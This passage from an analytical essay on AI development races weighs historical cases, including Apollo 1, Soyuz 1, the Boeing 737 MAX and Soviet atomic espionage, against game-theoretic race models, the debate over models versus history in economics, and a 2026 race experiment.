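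The best evidence of schedule pressure is in a footnote to the Senate report. James Webb, the head of NASA, testified that the redesigned spacecraft included some changes based on knowledge that NASA had at the time of the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". He gave the removal of combustible material as an example, but his sentence also covers changes based on knowledge gained after the fire, so the example could be of either kind. Either way, he admitted that NASA had put off some improvements to save time.

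The schedule came from the rivalry. In 1961, weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit, President Kennedy set the goal of landing on the Moon by the end of the decade. The committee still defended the date, mainly as a management tool, arguing that the programme would take more time and money without it. Two of its members, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, added that NASA must not treat the date as fixed and that landing a little later for safety would be no disaster.

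The contractor, North American Aviation, also had problems. According to *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, a NASA review in late 1965 found that the company's missed deadlines had forced changes to the whole programme's schedule. NASA officials testified that these problems were unrelated to the fire. Brooke and Percy pointed out that the spacecraft that burned was on the production line during the review, but they didn't claim that the problems caused the fire.

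The delay and expense that followed the Apollo 1 fire give a rough idea of what earlier safety work would have required. NASA expected the first crewed flight to be 17 or 18 months late, and its estimate for the whole programme rose by 472 million dollars, or about 2 per cent. Astronauts still landed on the Moon in July 1969, so NASA could have made many of the safety changes before the fire and probably still have met Kennedy's deadline. However, it took other risks to make up time, such as sending Apollo 8 around the Moon on the first crewed flight of the Saturn V. The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* treated a reliable spacecraft as a requirement for both safety and the mission's success, which is another reason to doubt that every precaution sets a competitor back.

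Three months after the Apollo fire, the parachute of the Soviet spacecraft Soyuz 1 failed, killing Vladimir Komarov, the only person aboard. All three earlier attempts to launch an uncrewed Soyuz had gone badly wrong. The Soviet Union had also sent nobody into space for two years, while the United States had flown ten Gemini crews. The official inquiry looked for a technical cause and concluded that the main parachute had stuck in its container.

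Most evidence of political pressure comes from diaries and memoirs that appeared decades later and describe officials who wanted a success in time for the May Day holiday. Historians doubt the most dramatic story, in which engineers listed 203 faults and the leadership ignored them, because it rests largely on one former KGB officer's memory. It is also unclear whether waiting longer would have saved Komarov, since the parachute had worked on the previous test flight and another test might not have revealed the fault. But launching a person after three failures was reckless whatever the cause of the crash.

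The Soviet Union took its most obvious gamble of the space race in 1964, when it put three cosmonauts into a capsule designed for one, which left no room for spacesuits. This let it fly a three-person crew before the Americans had flown two people together. Nobody died, so a study of only the fatal missions would miss this gamble.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX has the best company records of the five cases. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the staff of its Democratic majority, draws on an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, airlines, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and others. With these records, we can trace the effect of Boeing's rivalry with Airbus step by step.

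In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, with new engines that were expected to use up to 15 per cent less fuel. The next month, the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that he didn't expect Boeing to put new engines on the 737. He preferred to design a new aircraft for the end of the decade. In the spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft. In August Boeing announced the MAX, a 737 with new engines. One analyst estimated the cost at about 3 billion dollars, compared with 10 billion for a new design.

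The larger engines affected the aircraft's stability, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing's records show several decisions that traded safety for money or time. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the tests that check whether changes have disrupted the aircraft's electronics, in order to save money. In 2013 managers rejected a backup airspeed indicator because of its cost and because it might have forced airlines to train pilots in simulators. Minutes of a meeting that year record a concern that calling MCAS a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing's staff planned to describe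 it as an addition to an existing system. Boeing also knew, but did not tell the FAA, that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, compared with the four seconds assumed in federal guidance.

AirlineRatings' *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* rejects the committee's finding that pressure to compete with Airbus endangered the aircraft, and criticizes the committee for relying on the general press. The story of the call from American Airlines does come from the New York Times, but Boeing's change of mind and American's order are public facts, and the evidence of cuts comes from Boeing's own documents.

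A better objection is that the committee also found other reasons for the cuts. Current and former employees told it that Boeing began putting profit before engineering after its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas. Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019, so it could have paid for more tests. After two battery fires on an earlier Boeing aircraft, the 787, investigators also found flawed safety assumptions and weak FAA oversight.

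The rivalry therefore explains some parts of the story much better than others. Without the A320neo, Boeing would probably not have put new engines on the 737, so the plane would not have had MCAS and these two accidents would not have happened. Competition also gave Boeing a reason to hurry and to save airlines the cost of training. It doesn't explain why a company with billions to spare economized on tests. Boeing might well have made similar mistakes on the new aircraft it had wanted to build.

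### Why airlines compete and still get safer

Boeing and Airbus have competed for decades, as have the airlines that buy from them, and flying has become much safer over the same period. Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a colleague estimate that worldwide, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk fell by a factor of about 39, even though the later period includes both 737 MAX crashes. In the United States, the risk kept falling after the government opened airlines to much freer competition in 1978.

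Better engines, radar and simulators explain much of this. But companies also had to want safer aircraft and know how to get them, and four features of the industry helped with both.

Liability makes companies pay for some of the harm they cause. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge over the 737 MAX, mostly in compensation to airlines and the families of crash victims.

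*Shared accident investigation* lets rival manufacturers learn from each other's crashes, so Airbus can apply the lessons of a Boeing crash without having a similar one itself. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the inquiry, and the countries where it was designed and built take part. The aim is to prevent further accidents rather than to assign blame.

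*Certification* stops a manufacturer from selling an airliner until a regulator has approved it. This removes much of the benefit of skipping precautions, since a manufacturer cannot win the market with an aircraft that fails the checks.

Airlines and passengers can't judge whether a flight computer is safe, but they hear about accidents, so a manufacturer with a bad safety record may lose orders.

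The MAX shows how these protections can fail in the same industry. Certification was the only one of the four that could have stopped the first crash directly. But the FAA had delegated much of this work to Boeing employees, and in a 2016 survey 39 per cent of those who replied said they felt undue pressure. Boeing also withheld information the FAA needed. The other three protections work mainly through the fear of a crash or the lessons from one, and they were slow. Boeing's share price rose from 383 dollars a few weeks before the first crash to 440 dollars shortly before the second. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, and after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

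This explanation fits the history, but the four features have existed together for so long that nobody can tell from aviation alone how much each contributes. The explanation also depends on accidents being small enough to learn from. An industry whose first serious accident could harm everyone would have to rely on testing and certification for its safety.

### The five cases side by side

| Case | How close? | What did they know? | How hostile? | Did rivalry reduce safety? | Who bore the harm? |
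|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Manhattan Project** | Level until mid-1942, then no real rival | The Americans overestimated Germany; the Germans missed the scale of the American project | At war | No clear evidence | Two laboratory workers in the accidents; Japanese civilians when the bombs were used |
| **Missile gap** | The Americans were ahead but believed they were behind | Large American overestimates, encouraged by Soviet bluffing | Very, but not at war | Probably, in the R-16 explosion | Soviet launch crews; everyone faced a greater risk of nuclear war |
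| **Space race** | The Americans were ahead by 1967 | The American schedule was public; Soviet plans were mostly secret | Very, but not at war | Yes, though its part in the deaths is uncertain | Crews |
| **737 MAX** | Close, with Boeing responding to Airbus | Orders and aircraft were public | Commercial rivals | Partly, along with Boeing's own priorities | Passengers and crews |
| **Aviation as a whole** | Close for decades | Shared accident findings | Commercial rivals | Not enough to stop safety improving | Passengers and crews, at a falling rate |

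The cases establish that rivalry can lead people to give up safety. Webb's testimony and Boeing's records are especially good evidence because they show organisations choosing to save time or money on particular precautions. Aviation as a whole is equally good evidence that close competition doesn't always make a technology more dangerous.

The cases give less support to the narrower claim that danger increases as the gap closes. Boeing was responding to a competitor's new product, and the Soviet Union was behind in both long-range missiles and the race to the Moon. Their gambles look more like those of the weak teams in the 2016 model with private information, which take risks because they are unlikely to win otherwise. NASA doesn't fit this pattern, because it put off safety changes while it was probably ahead.

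Hostility between rivals doesn't predict carelessness very well. The strongest documentary evidence of safety cuts comes from the competition between Boeing and Airbus, which bore each other no special ill will, whereas the Manhattan Project scientists, who feared Hitler, checked whether their bomb would ignite the atmosphere. That accident would have killed the scientists and everyone they knew, while Boeing's managers were not the people most at risk from the 737 MAX. This is one reason to think it matters who bears the harm, but two cases can't separate that factor from all the other differences between a wartime laboratory and an aircraft maker.

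### Mistaken beliefs and prestige

In the simple race models, developers know the true odds even when they don't know each other's capabilities. The officials who believed in the missile gap had the odds badly wrong. A similar mistake could greatly raise the risk of disaster in the 2016 model. At enmity 1, a leader with a lead of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.8. If it wrongly believes its lead is only 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the risk of disaster rises from 0.2 to 0.9 even though its actual lead hasn't changed.

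One newer model, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, is closer to the history of the bomb. In it, two firms may race forever if each takes too long to learn that the other has stopped. The Americans needed more than two years to be reasonably sure that Germany had stopped, and even then they continued, because they had acquired a second reason to build the bomb. A model in which the rival is the only reason to hurry would wrongly predict that they stopped.

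Races based on mistaken beliefs about a rival may be common among military technologies. American intelligence overestimated the Soviet bomber fleet in the 1950s. In the 1970s the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because it believed that the United States was secretly continuing a programme that had in fact closed. Intelligence agencies also underestimate rivals. The United States expected the Soviet Union to take much longer to build an atomic bomb than it did. Some of the mistakes were reasonable. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists accepts that American scientists were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given what they knew.

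The same article suggests that such errors may be especially likely with AI, because software is harder for outsiders to verify than missiles. It cites the AI expert Missy Cummings's argument that a country could fake advances and lead others to spend heavily on copying them. Companies are easier to fool about unreleased systems, which they can only guess at, than about released products.

Prestige also changes how a race works. Hatz cites research by Barnhart that stresses its role in the space race between the United States and the Soviet Union. The models can treat prestige as a larger prize, but this leaves out the deadlines that come with it. A May Day flight or a Moon landing "before this decade is out" ties the work to a date that has little to do with how close the rival is, so the pressure may continue even when the leader is well ahead.

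Publicity also affects how careful a developer is. A public disaster damages prestige, which should make a developer that wants prestige more careful. But if it can hide its failures, it gets credit for its successes and loses less prestige from its accidents. The Soviet Union usually announced its flights only after launch and kept the R-16 explosion secret for decades, while NASA launched in front of television cameras. NASA's openness led to a public inquiry and a redesign after the Apollo fire, though it hadn't prevented the fire.

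Five cases are too few to show how often rivalry makes people careless, and they are not fully independent. The missile and space races involved the same two governments and some of the same rockets, and the MAX is part of aviation history. All five are famous, so they probably include more drama and disasters than a typical race. The most useful addition would be a close commercial race with weak regulation and no famous accident.

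## The debate over models and history in political economy

Economists and political scientists have argued since the 1830s about whether to trust deductions from assumed motives or evidence from past cases. Most of their arguments also apply to AI races, though some depend on conditions that don't hold for AI.

### Reasoning from assumed motives

Mill's 1836 essay on method, reprinted in *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy*, contrasts two ways to judge whether absolute kings are likely to govern for their subjects' good or to oppress them. "Practical men" would look at how particular despots behaved. "Theorists" would ask how people in general behave and conclude that a despot will misuse his power, even if history contained no despots. Mill points out that both rely on experience, but the theorists draw on a wider range of it.

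Mill sided with the theorists because history almost never provides a clean comparison. To learn from cases whether restricting trade makes a country poorer, one would need two countries alike in everything that affects wealth except their trade policy. Two technology races that differ only in the size of the lead would be just as hard to find. Mill proposed assuming that people want as much wealth as possible for as little effort as possible, deducing what they would do, and then correcting for other influences. He called these influences "disturbing causes" and compared them to friction in mechanics.

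The 2016 race model uses Mill's method of deducing behavior from a motive, but replaces the wish for wealth with the wish to win. Mill's argument is a good answer to people who reject the model because AI has no real precedent, since a deduction from motives doesn't need one. But he accepted assuming a single motive only in areas of life where wealth is the main and acknowledged aim. The Irish economist T. E. Cliffe Leslie later objected that the "desire for wealth" is one name for many desires with different effects. The same objection applies to the desire to win an AI race, since a company may want profit or fame, or may want to stop a less careful rival from winning. In the 2016 model, a developer with only the last of these motives has zero enmity, so it gains nothing by winning with a system less safe than its rival's.

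Mill's method of correction also works badly for races. He thought one could work out the effect of each cause separately and then add or subtract the effects. In the 2016 model, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety by 0.2 if its lead is 0.2, but by 0.4 if its lead is 0.4. The effect of enmity depends on the size of the lead, so one cannot calculate it once and apply it to every race.

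Mill thought history should be used to check theory. When events differ from a prediction, they may reveal a cause the theorist overlooked. He thought this check essential because a neat deduction makes people less likely to suspect that something is missing. He compared a theorist who skips it to a geographer who can give a sailor the latitude and longitude of every place but can't tell him where his ship is. Similarly, Fudenberg and Koh's three regions show when racing and pacing are equilibria, but someone else has to find out which region today's companies are in.

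In a passage from 1883 that Mises Wire quotes, the Austrian economist Carl Menger called testing exact economic theory against experience "simply a methodological absurdity", like correcting geometry by measuring real objects. Gustav Schmoller led the younger German Historical School, which wanted economics to start from detailed description. He replied the same year, in *On the Methodology of the Sciences of the State and Society*, that anyone who starts from hypotheses gets only hypothetical conclusions and shouldn't call them exact. He accepted that assuming self-interest had helped to explain simple market prices. But he compared relying on that assumption alone to analysing air by studying only the nitrogen because there is more of it, and said a chemist who did that would be thrown out of the laboratory. In a review ten years earlier, he had asked whether the psychology behind economic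 life changes between peoples and periods.

Menger is right about the algebra, because no historical race could show that the 2016 model's equations have a different solution. But we can't use that solution to draw conclusions about AI companies until someone shows by observation that these companies resemble the teams in the model.

Schmoller's nitrogen example is a serious objection to race models, because most of them leave out certification and liability, which seem to have done much to make flying safer despite fierce competition. Horn and Kolev (2020), in *Dispute on Method or Dispute on Institutional Context?*, think Menger and Schmoller really disagreed about whether the results of economic theory hold regardless of the surrounding laws, customs and state. If Schmoller was right that the results depend on these institutions, a model of a race without regulators may be a poor guide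 to a race with them.

His own remedy, to collect and classify many more observations before generalising, suits AI less well. Few past races had comparable stakes, and if a single AI race could end in catastrophe, nobody can wait for a large sample. He also claimed one complete observation would be enough, because the same causes must produce the same effects. But it is hard to know when an observation is complete. Even with an estimated 600,000 pages of records, congressional investigators could not fully separate Airbus's pressure on Boeing from Boeing's own priorities.

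Menger answered Schmoller's review in 1884 with an angry pamphlet. Schmoller sent it back with a letter saying that he usually threw such personal attacks into the oven or the dustbin unread. He later became more conciliatory, and Horn and Kolev quote his 1898 remark that induction and deduction are "like the two legs of a walking man". They also cite Cook and Tribe's summary of the quarrel, in which Menger denied that anyone could build theory by induction, though Schmoller had never tried to, and Schmoller insisted that it was possible but never showed how.

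### Judging a model by its predictions

In 1953 the American economist Milton Friedman argued that a theory's assumptions are good enough if it predicts well, so critics who call them unrealistic are applying the wrong test. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum works well for a ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather, although the air pressure is the same for both. Comparing that pressure, about 15 pounds per square inch, with the zero that the formula assumes therefore can't show when the formula will work. Similarly, a theory that treats the leaves on a tree as if each one sought the most sunlight predicts their density well, even though leaves don't seek anything.

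Race modellers could use this argument to defend the assumption that a team chooses its safety level only once, or that a company has a single mind. The defence would be good if their models had a record of correct predictions, but the 2016 model's main result is a probability of disaster in a race that may happen only once. Either a disaster or a safe outcome would be compatible with a risk of 0.42 and with a risk of 0.67. People know from experience that ignoring air resistance works for a falling ball and not for a feather, but nobody has seen enough AI races to know whether the models' simplifications work for them.

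The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied to Friedman in 1992 with the example of a used car. A road test shows how the car runs today, but a buyer who wants to know how it will run in other conditions should also look under the hood. Race models are meant for conditions in which nobody has tested them, so the realism of their assumptions matters more than it does for a theory with a long record of success.

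The 2016 model makes one prediction that researchers can check, that a leader takes fewer precautions when a known lead shrinks. But when such a prediction fails, modellers can often revise the model to fit the result. Donald Green and Ian Shapiro complained about this in *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994). Rational choice theory explains politics by assuming that people choose whatever best serves their aims, and Green and Shapiro concluded that its applications to American politics had produced few new and well-tested findings. One of their topics was voting. A single vote almost never decides an election, so people who care only about the result should stay at home if voting takes any effort. Millions vote anyway, and some theorists accounted for this by adding the satisfaction of doing one's duty. With that addition, the theory can fit high or low turnout equally well.

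Enmity can play the same role in a race model. At enmity 1, a leader with a lead of 0.2 should choose a safety level of 0.2. If a real leader in that position chose 0.8, a modeller could make the model fit perfectly by concluding that enmity was only 0.25. A modeller could fit any safety level from 0.2 to 1 this way by choosing a suitable value of enmity. To test the model, researchers would have to estimate enmity from other evidence, such as what a company's leaders wrote about the prospect of a rival succeeding, before they looked at the company's safety work.

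Some defenders of rational choice, including Kenneth Shepsle, answered that scholars give up a theory only when they have a better one, and that Green and Shapiro hadn't offered one. This answer is reasonable for researchers choosing what to work on, but less convincing for a government deciding whether to act on a race model, because the government can treat the size of the danger as unknown.

### Consistency and evidence

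Walt (1999), in *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?*, made a similar complaint about mathematical models of war and security. He argued that a theory should be consistent and precise, original, and supported by evidence, and he valued the last two standards most. He counted 89 articles with a formal model in four leading journals between 1989 and 1998, and 54 of them (about 60 per cent) contained no systematic evidence. Walt gave no matching figure for articles without models, so although his count shows that modellers tested too little, it does not show that they tested less than other scholars.

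Walt also found weaknesses in some of the tests that modellers did carry out. His main example was *War and Reason*, by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman, which models disputes between states as a game with eight possible outcomes. One of its cases is the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when Britain and France confronted each other in Sudan and France backed down. The model predicts that a state will give in only if it prefers that to war. But the book's only separate evidence about French preferences is the foreign minister's statement that war was better than national dishonour. Walt accepts that the minister was probably bluffing, but that would leave the book with no separate evidence of what France preferred.

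Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman also tested the model statistically on 707 pairs of European states. For each outcome, such as one state acquiescing, they checked whether it occurred when the model predicted it. In 442 pairs, the model predicted an outcome other than acquiescence, and acquiescence did not occur. Each of these pairs counts as a success, even if the model predicted negotiation and the result was war. A test of race models that recorded only whether there was an accident would have the same fault, because it could not distinguish a careful developer from one that skipped every precaution and was lucky.

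Another of Walt's criticisms applies to race models. More realistic games often have several equilibria, so one can't predict the outcome from logic alone. When racing and pacing are both equilibria, observing either one is no evidence against the model.

Several modellers replied later in 1999, and the book *Rational Choice and Security Studies* collects critical replies together with Walt's article. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow, in *Sorting Through the Wealth of Notions*, argued that consistency has to come first, because any statement follows from a contradiction and so no evidence can count against a theory that contradicts itself. They added that explicit assumptions make mistakes easier to find. As an example, they described a surprising equilibrium that they and a colleague had published in a model of crisis bargaining, which turned out to be a mathematical error. Zagare (1999), in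 *All Mortis, No Rigor*, likewise called formal models the strongest protection against bad arguments and criticised Walt for seeming to tolerate inconsistency. The title of Niou and Ordeshook's (1999) reply, *Return of the Luddites*, repeated an insult that Walt had accused modellers of using against sceptics.

Walt had also warned that scholars who don't use models might be marginalized in their field. Martin (1999), in *The Contributions of Rational Choice*, counted the methods used in six leading security journals from 1994 to 1998 and found the fear unjustified.

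Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow are right that logic comes before testing, since nobody can test a theory without knowing what it predicts. One of their examples shows why this is useful in practice. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, argued that two nuclear powers might each attack first out of fear that the other was about to. Robert Powell modeled such a crisis and found that the argument holds only if neither side can end the crisis by giving in. If either can, nuclear war happens only by accident. Similarly, teams in the 2016 race model can't withdraw or merge, and readers can see this because the equations list every choice a team has.

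But Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow themselves say that consistency is only a start, and Walt's point about evidence still holds for AI. Supporters of race models mostly rely on derivations, illustrations and, in Gan's case, calibration to assumed targets. Security scholars have shown that formal models can also be tested against evidence. Woosang Kim and Morrow deduced that war is not especially likely when a rising power draws level with a declining one, contrary to a common belief, and found that the evidence supported them. Their result is about war rather than carelessness, so it doesn't refute the claim about close AI races, but it shows that a plausible belief about evenly matched rivals can fail when tested.

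### Models that work like cases

Several later writers reject the choice between models and history because they think people learn from both in much the same way. In a 2000 article on "credible worlds", the economist Robert Sugden compared a model to a realistic novel. Both describe an imaginary world, from which readers infer what could happen in the real one. One of his examples is Schelling's model of housing, in which people who only want to avoid being heavily outnumbered by another group still end up in separate neighbourhoods. Real families don't move around a chessboard, as they do in the model, but the story is believable enough to make mild preferences a serious explanation of segregation.

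On this view, the 2016 race model is good evidence that rivalry could make AI developers careless, but weaker evidence that it usually does. A model, like a novel, can be believable even if the people in it are very unusual. Credibility also depends on the reader. Someone who already thinks of AI as a race will find the model's teams more lifelike than someone who thinks the companies are mistaken about the prize. Mill also warned that people tend to take the neatness of a system as evidence of its truth.

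Itzhak Gilboa and three colleagues argued in 2014 that economists often use models as analogies. A historian may say that competition in AI resembles the race for the atomic bomb, and a modeller may say that it resembles two teams choosing safety levels. Both describe a case and leave the audience to judge how similar it is to AI. This explains why economists can comfortably use models that contradict each other, since two analogies can both be useful without agreeing.

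If models are cases, the usual worries about case selection apply to them too. People who set out to study dangerous races are likely to build models in which races are dangerous, just as people who study accidents tend to find careless firms. The share of published models in which competition raises risk is therefore a poor estimate of how often competition raises risk in reality. Models still have a large advantage over historical cases, because a modeller can change the leader's head start and rerun the race with everything else the same, which a historian cannot do.

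In *Economics Rules* (2015), the economist Dani Rodrik describes economics as a collection of models, each right for some circumstances, and says the economist's skill lies in choosing among them. He pays most attention to "critical" assumptions, meaning those that would substantially change a model's conclusion if they were made more realistic. In models of AI races, one critical assumption is how soon a lab can detect and respond to a rival's speed-up. Fudenberg and Koh's model differs from Gan's on this point, and voluntary restraint can last in the first but not in the second. Rodrik also recommends testing a model's implications beyond what it was built to explain. For example, if rivalry causes cuts in safety, a developer would be expected to cut more on products that have a close competitor than on products that don't.

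His approach makes good use of the disagreements between race models, but he describes choosing a model as a craft rather than a procedure, so two skilled people may pick different models, and someone promoting a policy may pick the one that supports it. This risk is greater for AI than for most economic questions because outsiders can't easily check a critical assumption about what happens inside a lab.

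### Checking a model's mechanism

Researchers can also fit a model to a single episode. *Analytic Narratives* (1998), by Robert Bates, Avner Greif, Margaret Levi, Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and Barry Weingast, contains five such studies. In one, Greif explains how medieval Genoa kept the peace between its rival clans by hiring an outsider, the *podestà*, to govern for a limited term. The podestà brought enough soldiers to make attacks between clans unprofitable, but too few to take over the city. Greif's game-theoretic model explains why the arrangement was stable, and the historical record shows whether the clans and the podestà faced the choices that the model assumes.

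Jon Elster, a philosopher and social theorist, attacked the book in a 2000 review subtitled "A Case of Excessive Ambition". He objected that the studies often rely on inferring people's aims and beliefs from their behaviour, without separate evidence, and that they treat groups as if they were individuals. Years earlier, in a passage Walt quotes, he had set out the standard behind this criticism, which is that a person's desires and beliefs must have caused the action "in the right way", and that showing the action would have been rational is not enough.

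Bates and colleagues defended their method in the same journal. They had asked readers to judge each study by whether its assumptions fit the known facts, whether its conclusions follow, whether evidence confirms its implications, and how it compares with other explanations. This is a good answer to the charge that they were only telling plausible stories, but it doesn't replace evidence of motive. Boeing's records from the 737 MAX come close to Elster's standard because they include the reasons managers gave at the time. AI companies' records of this kind are mostly private. Elster's objection to treating groups as individuals also applies to almost every race model, since a company's safety staff and sales staff may want different things.

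Peter Lorentzen, Taylor Fravel and Jack Paine argued in 2017 that formal models are well suited to process tracing. A model specifies the actors and what they want, know and can do, and a researcher can look for each of these in the records of a case. A case can count for or against the model only if it meets the model's conditions. Their approach answers part of Elster's complaint, since it requires evidence of the actors' beliefs and aims as well as of the outcome.

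In *Theory and Credibility* (2021), Scott Ashworth, Christopher Berry and Ethan Bueno de Mesquita add that evidence bears on a comparative static only if everything the model holds fixed also stayed the same in the real episode, or if the researcher can allow for the differences. This condition is hard to meet in the history of technology races, because events that narrow a lead usually change something else too. (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita also co-wrote the 2026 model of the race to AGI. He is not the Bruce Bueno de Mesquita who replied to Walt.)

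### Soviet atomic spies as a test

The version of the 2016 model in which every team's capability is public predicts that a leader takes fewer precautions when its lead narrows. This prediction is specific enough for process tracing. If it holds in a real case, the records should show that the lead shrank, that the leader knew this while it could still respond, and that it then dropped or shortened particular precautions because of the rival. If the leader's enmity also changed substantially, the researcher can't tell which change caused the cuts.

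*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study posted on online forums, covers an episode that looks promising as a historical case because spies helped the Soviet Union catch up with the United States. They passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project. Two of them separately supplied the design of the American plutonium bomb, which the Soviet Union copied for its first test in August 1949. Fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees were spies, and most of the spies acted out of political conviction rather than for money.

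Historians disagree about how much time spying saved the Soviet Union. David Holloway estimated that it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which would mean the spies saved it two or three years. Michael Gordin doubts that they saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen information so laboriously, though he accepts that it removed a lot of uncertainty. The study mostly agrees with Holloway, reasonably arguing that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, but it calls his figure a subjective guess.

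By Holloway's figures, spying let the Soviet Union test its bomb four years after the Americans instead of six or seven. If years are a good measure of the lead, spying reduced it by about 33 to 43 percent. In the 2016 model, a leader that was already below full safety and knew its lead had shrunk would reduce its safety level by the same proportion.

| What the records should show | What the study reports |
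|---|---|
| The lead shrank | Probably, by two or three years, though Gordin doubts that any time was saved |
| The leader knew in time to respond | Mostly not, because the extent of the spying was still secret in the late 1940s |
| The leader cut particular precautions | No evidence either way |
| It did so because of the rival | No evidence either way |
| Enmity stayed about the same | Probably not, because discoveries of spying increased distrust |

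The second row alone prevents the case from being a fair test. Allied officials discovered one spy, Alan Nunn May, in 1946, but identified Klaus Fuchs, one of the two most important, only in 1949. The model doesn't predict any response to a loss that the leader hasn't noticed. The Americans had also deliberately given away some of their lead. Five days after bombing Hiroshima, they published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that Soviet engineers used as a general guide. The United States had already won the race to build the first bomb in July 1945, whereas the model's teams choose their precautions before anyone wins.

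The study contains no evidence about safety levels in either country's programme. It draws its conclusion about safety by applying the model by Armstrong and colleagues to three effects of espionage (a smaller lead, more knowledge of rivals and greater enmity). It also reports the finding by Stafford and colleagues that a closer race can sometimes be safer, but argues that the rise in enmity would outweigh this. The history therefore supports only the claims about speed and distrust, and citing the study as historical confirmation of the model would be circular.

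The study reports that Nunn May's exposure may have made international control of nuclear weapons less likely. This is good evidence of distrust, but distrust is not the same as enmity in the model's sense. American leaders might have trusted the Soviet Union less after 1946 without changing their view of a Soviet victory, which they may already have considered about as bad as any outcome could be.

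Spying may also have made the Soviet programme more careful in one respect. Its leaders had reason to fear execution if the first test failed, and two matching copies of a design that had already worked gave them confidence in it. A laggard that steals a tested design may gain both speed and reliability, whereas in the 2016 model a laggard can catch up only by giving up precautions.

A better test would start in September 1949, when the United States detected the Soviet explosion and learned that its lead was much smaller than most officials had thought. Four months later, President Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb to go ahead, which shows that the news made the Americans hurry. To find out whether it also made them less careful, a researcher could compare their plans for nuclear tests, reactors and the handling of plutonium before and after the discovery. These plans include the decision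 to open a test site in Nevada, much nearer to American towns than the earlier sites in the Pacific. But the Korean War began in June 1950, so the researcher would have to separate its effects from those of the smaller lead.

The study draws several lessons for AI from the same history. Spies matter most when the leader's advantage lies in abstract ideas that are easy to pass on, and less when it lies in computing power or researchers' unwritten sense of which problems are promising. Because espionage probably raises risk, people who care about safety may want to prevent it even if they don't mind which side wins. Secrecy is the obvious defence, but according to the study it tends to last longer than it is needed and can make dangerous systems harder to understand.

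One commenter doubted that any game-theoretic model could give reliable guidance about espionage, because leaving out a single move available to real rivals might ruin the result. Another answered that this scepticism "proves too much", since anyone who applied it consistently could hardly predict anything. The first commenter replied that he was objecting only to game theory, which he called "brittle", and to a conclusion that no other method supported.

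The second commenter is right that an omission doesn't make a model useless, since every prediction leaves something out. But the critic's narrower point is correct for this study, because the study's conclusion about safety rests on models alone. History can also show whether a particular omission matters. Some American officers argued for a preventive war against the Soviet Union around 1950, so the move missing from the model was a real option, but the government rejected it.

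The critic and the study's author disagreed about secrecy. The critic pointed out that a leader can relax only if it knows it is ahead, and that with perfect secrecy it would have to assume its rivals were level with it. The author replied that projects could keep their techniques secret while everyone knew roughly how capable they were. The critic then asked how anyone could get projects to disclose their capabilities honestly and credibly. His question matters for testing the model as well as for policy, because researchers studying how a leader responded to a shrinking lead first have to establish how large it believed the lead was.

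## Experiments, simulation games and the conduct of AI developers

Like a modeller, an experimenter can fix the prize in a race, show both sides the exact gap between them and record every choice. But unlike the teams in a model, which do only what its assumptions imply, people in an experiment may act in ways that nobody expected.

### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other participant's company. Participants earned £2 for about 20 minutes' work, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended partly on the race.

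In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each player also earned 1 point if both chose safe development and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

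The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. Each pair played with a maximum chance of a setback of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The winner's actual chance was this maximum multiplied by the share of their choices that were unsafe.

Suppose the maximum risk of a setback is 90 per cent and the race lasts the expected nine rounds. Two players who always choose safety tie and get 59 points each. If one makes a single unsafe choice, in the first round, that player wins by half a step and gets 110.4 points with a 10 per cent risk of losing them, an average of about 99. The other player gets 8.6. If both are unsafe throughout, each expects only 6.8 points. A player with a tiny lead wins the whole prize, as in the 2016 model, and the loser runs no risk of a setback, however many unsafe choices they made.

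Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that players would choose unsafe development less often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60. Players in both groups chose it about 56 per cent of the time. Their willingness to take risks with money, measured in a separate test, didn't predict their choices either.

This fits poorly with models in which competitors respond closely to payoffs. The experimenters built an evolutionary model of the same game, in which players imitate successful strategies. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that, with standard settings, the model predicts unsafe choices 98 per cent of the time when the maximum risk is 60 per cent, and 2 per cent of the time when it is 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han matched the real players' behaviour more closely by assuming that imitators barely notice which strategies earn more.

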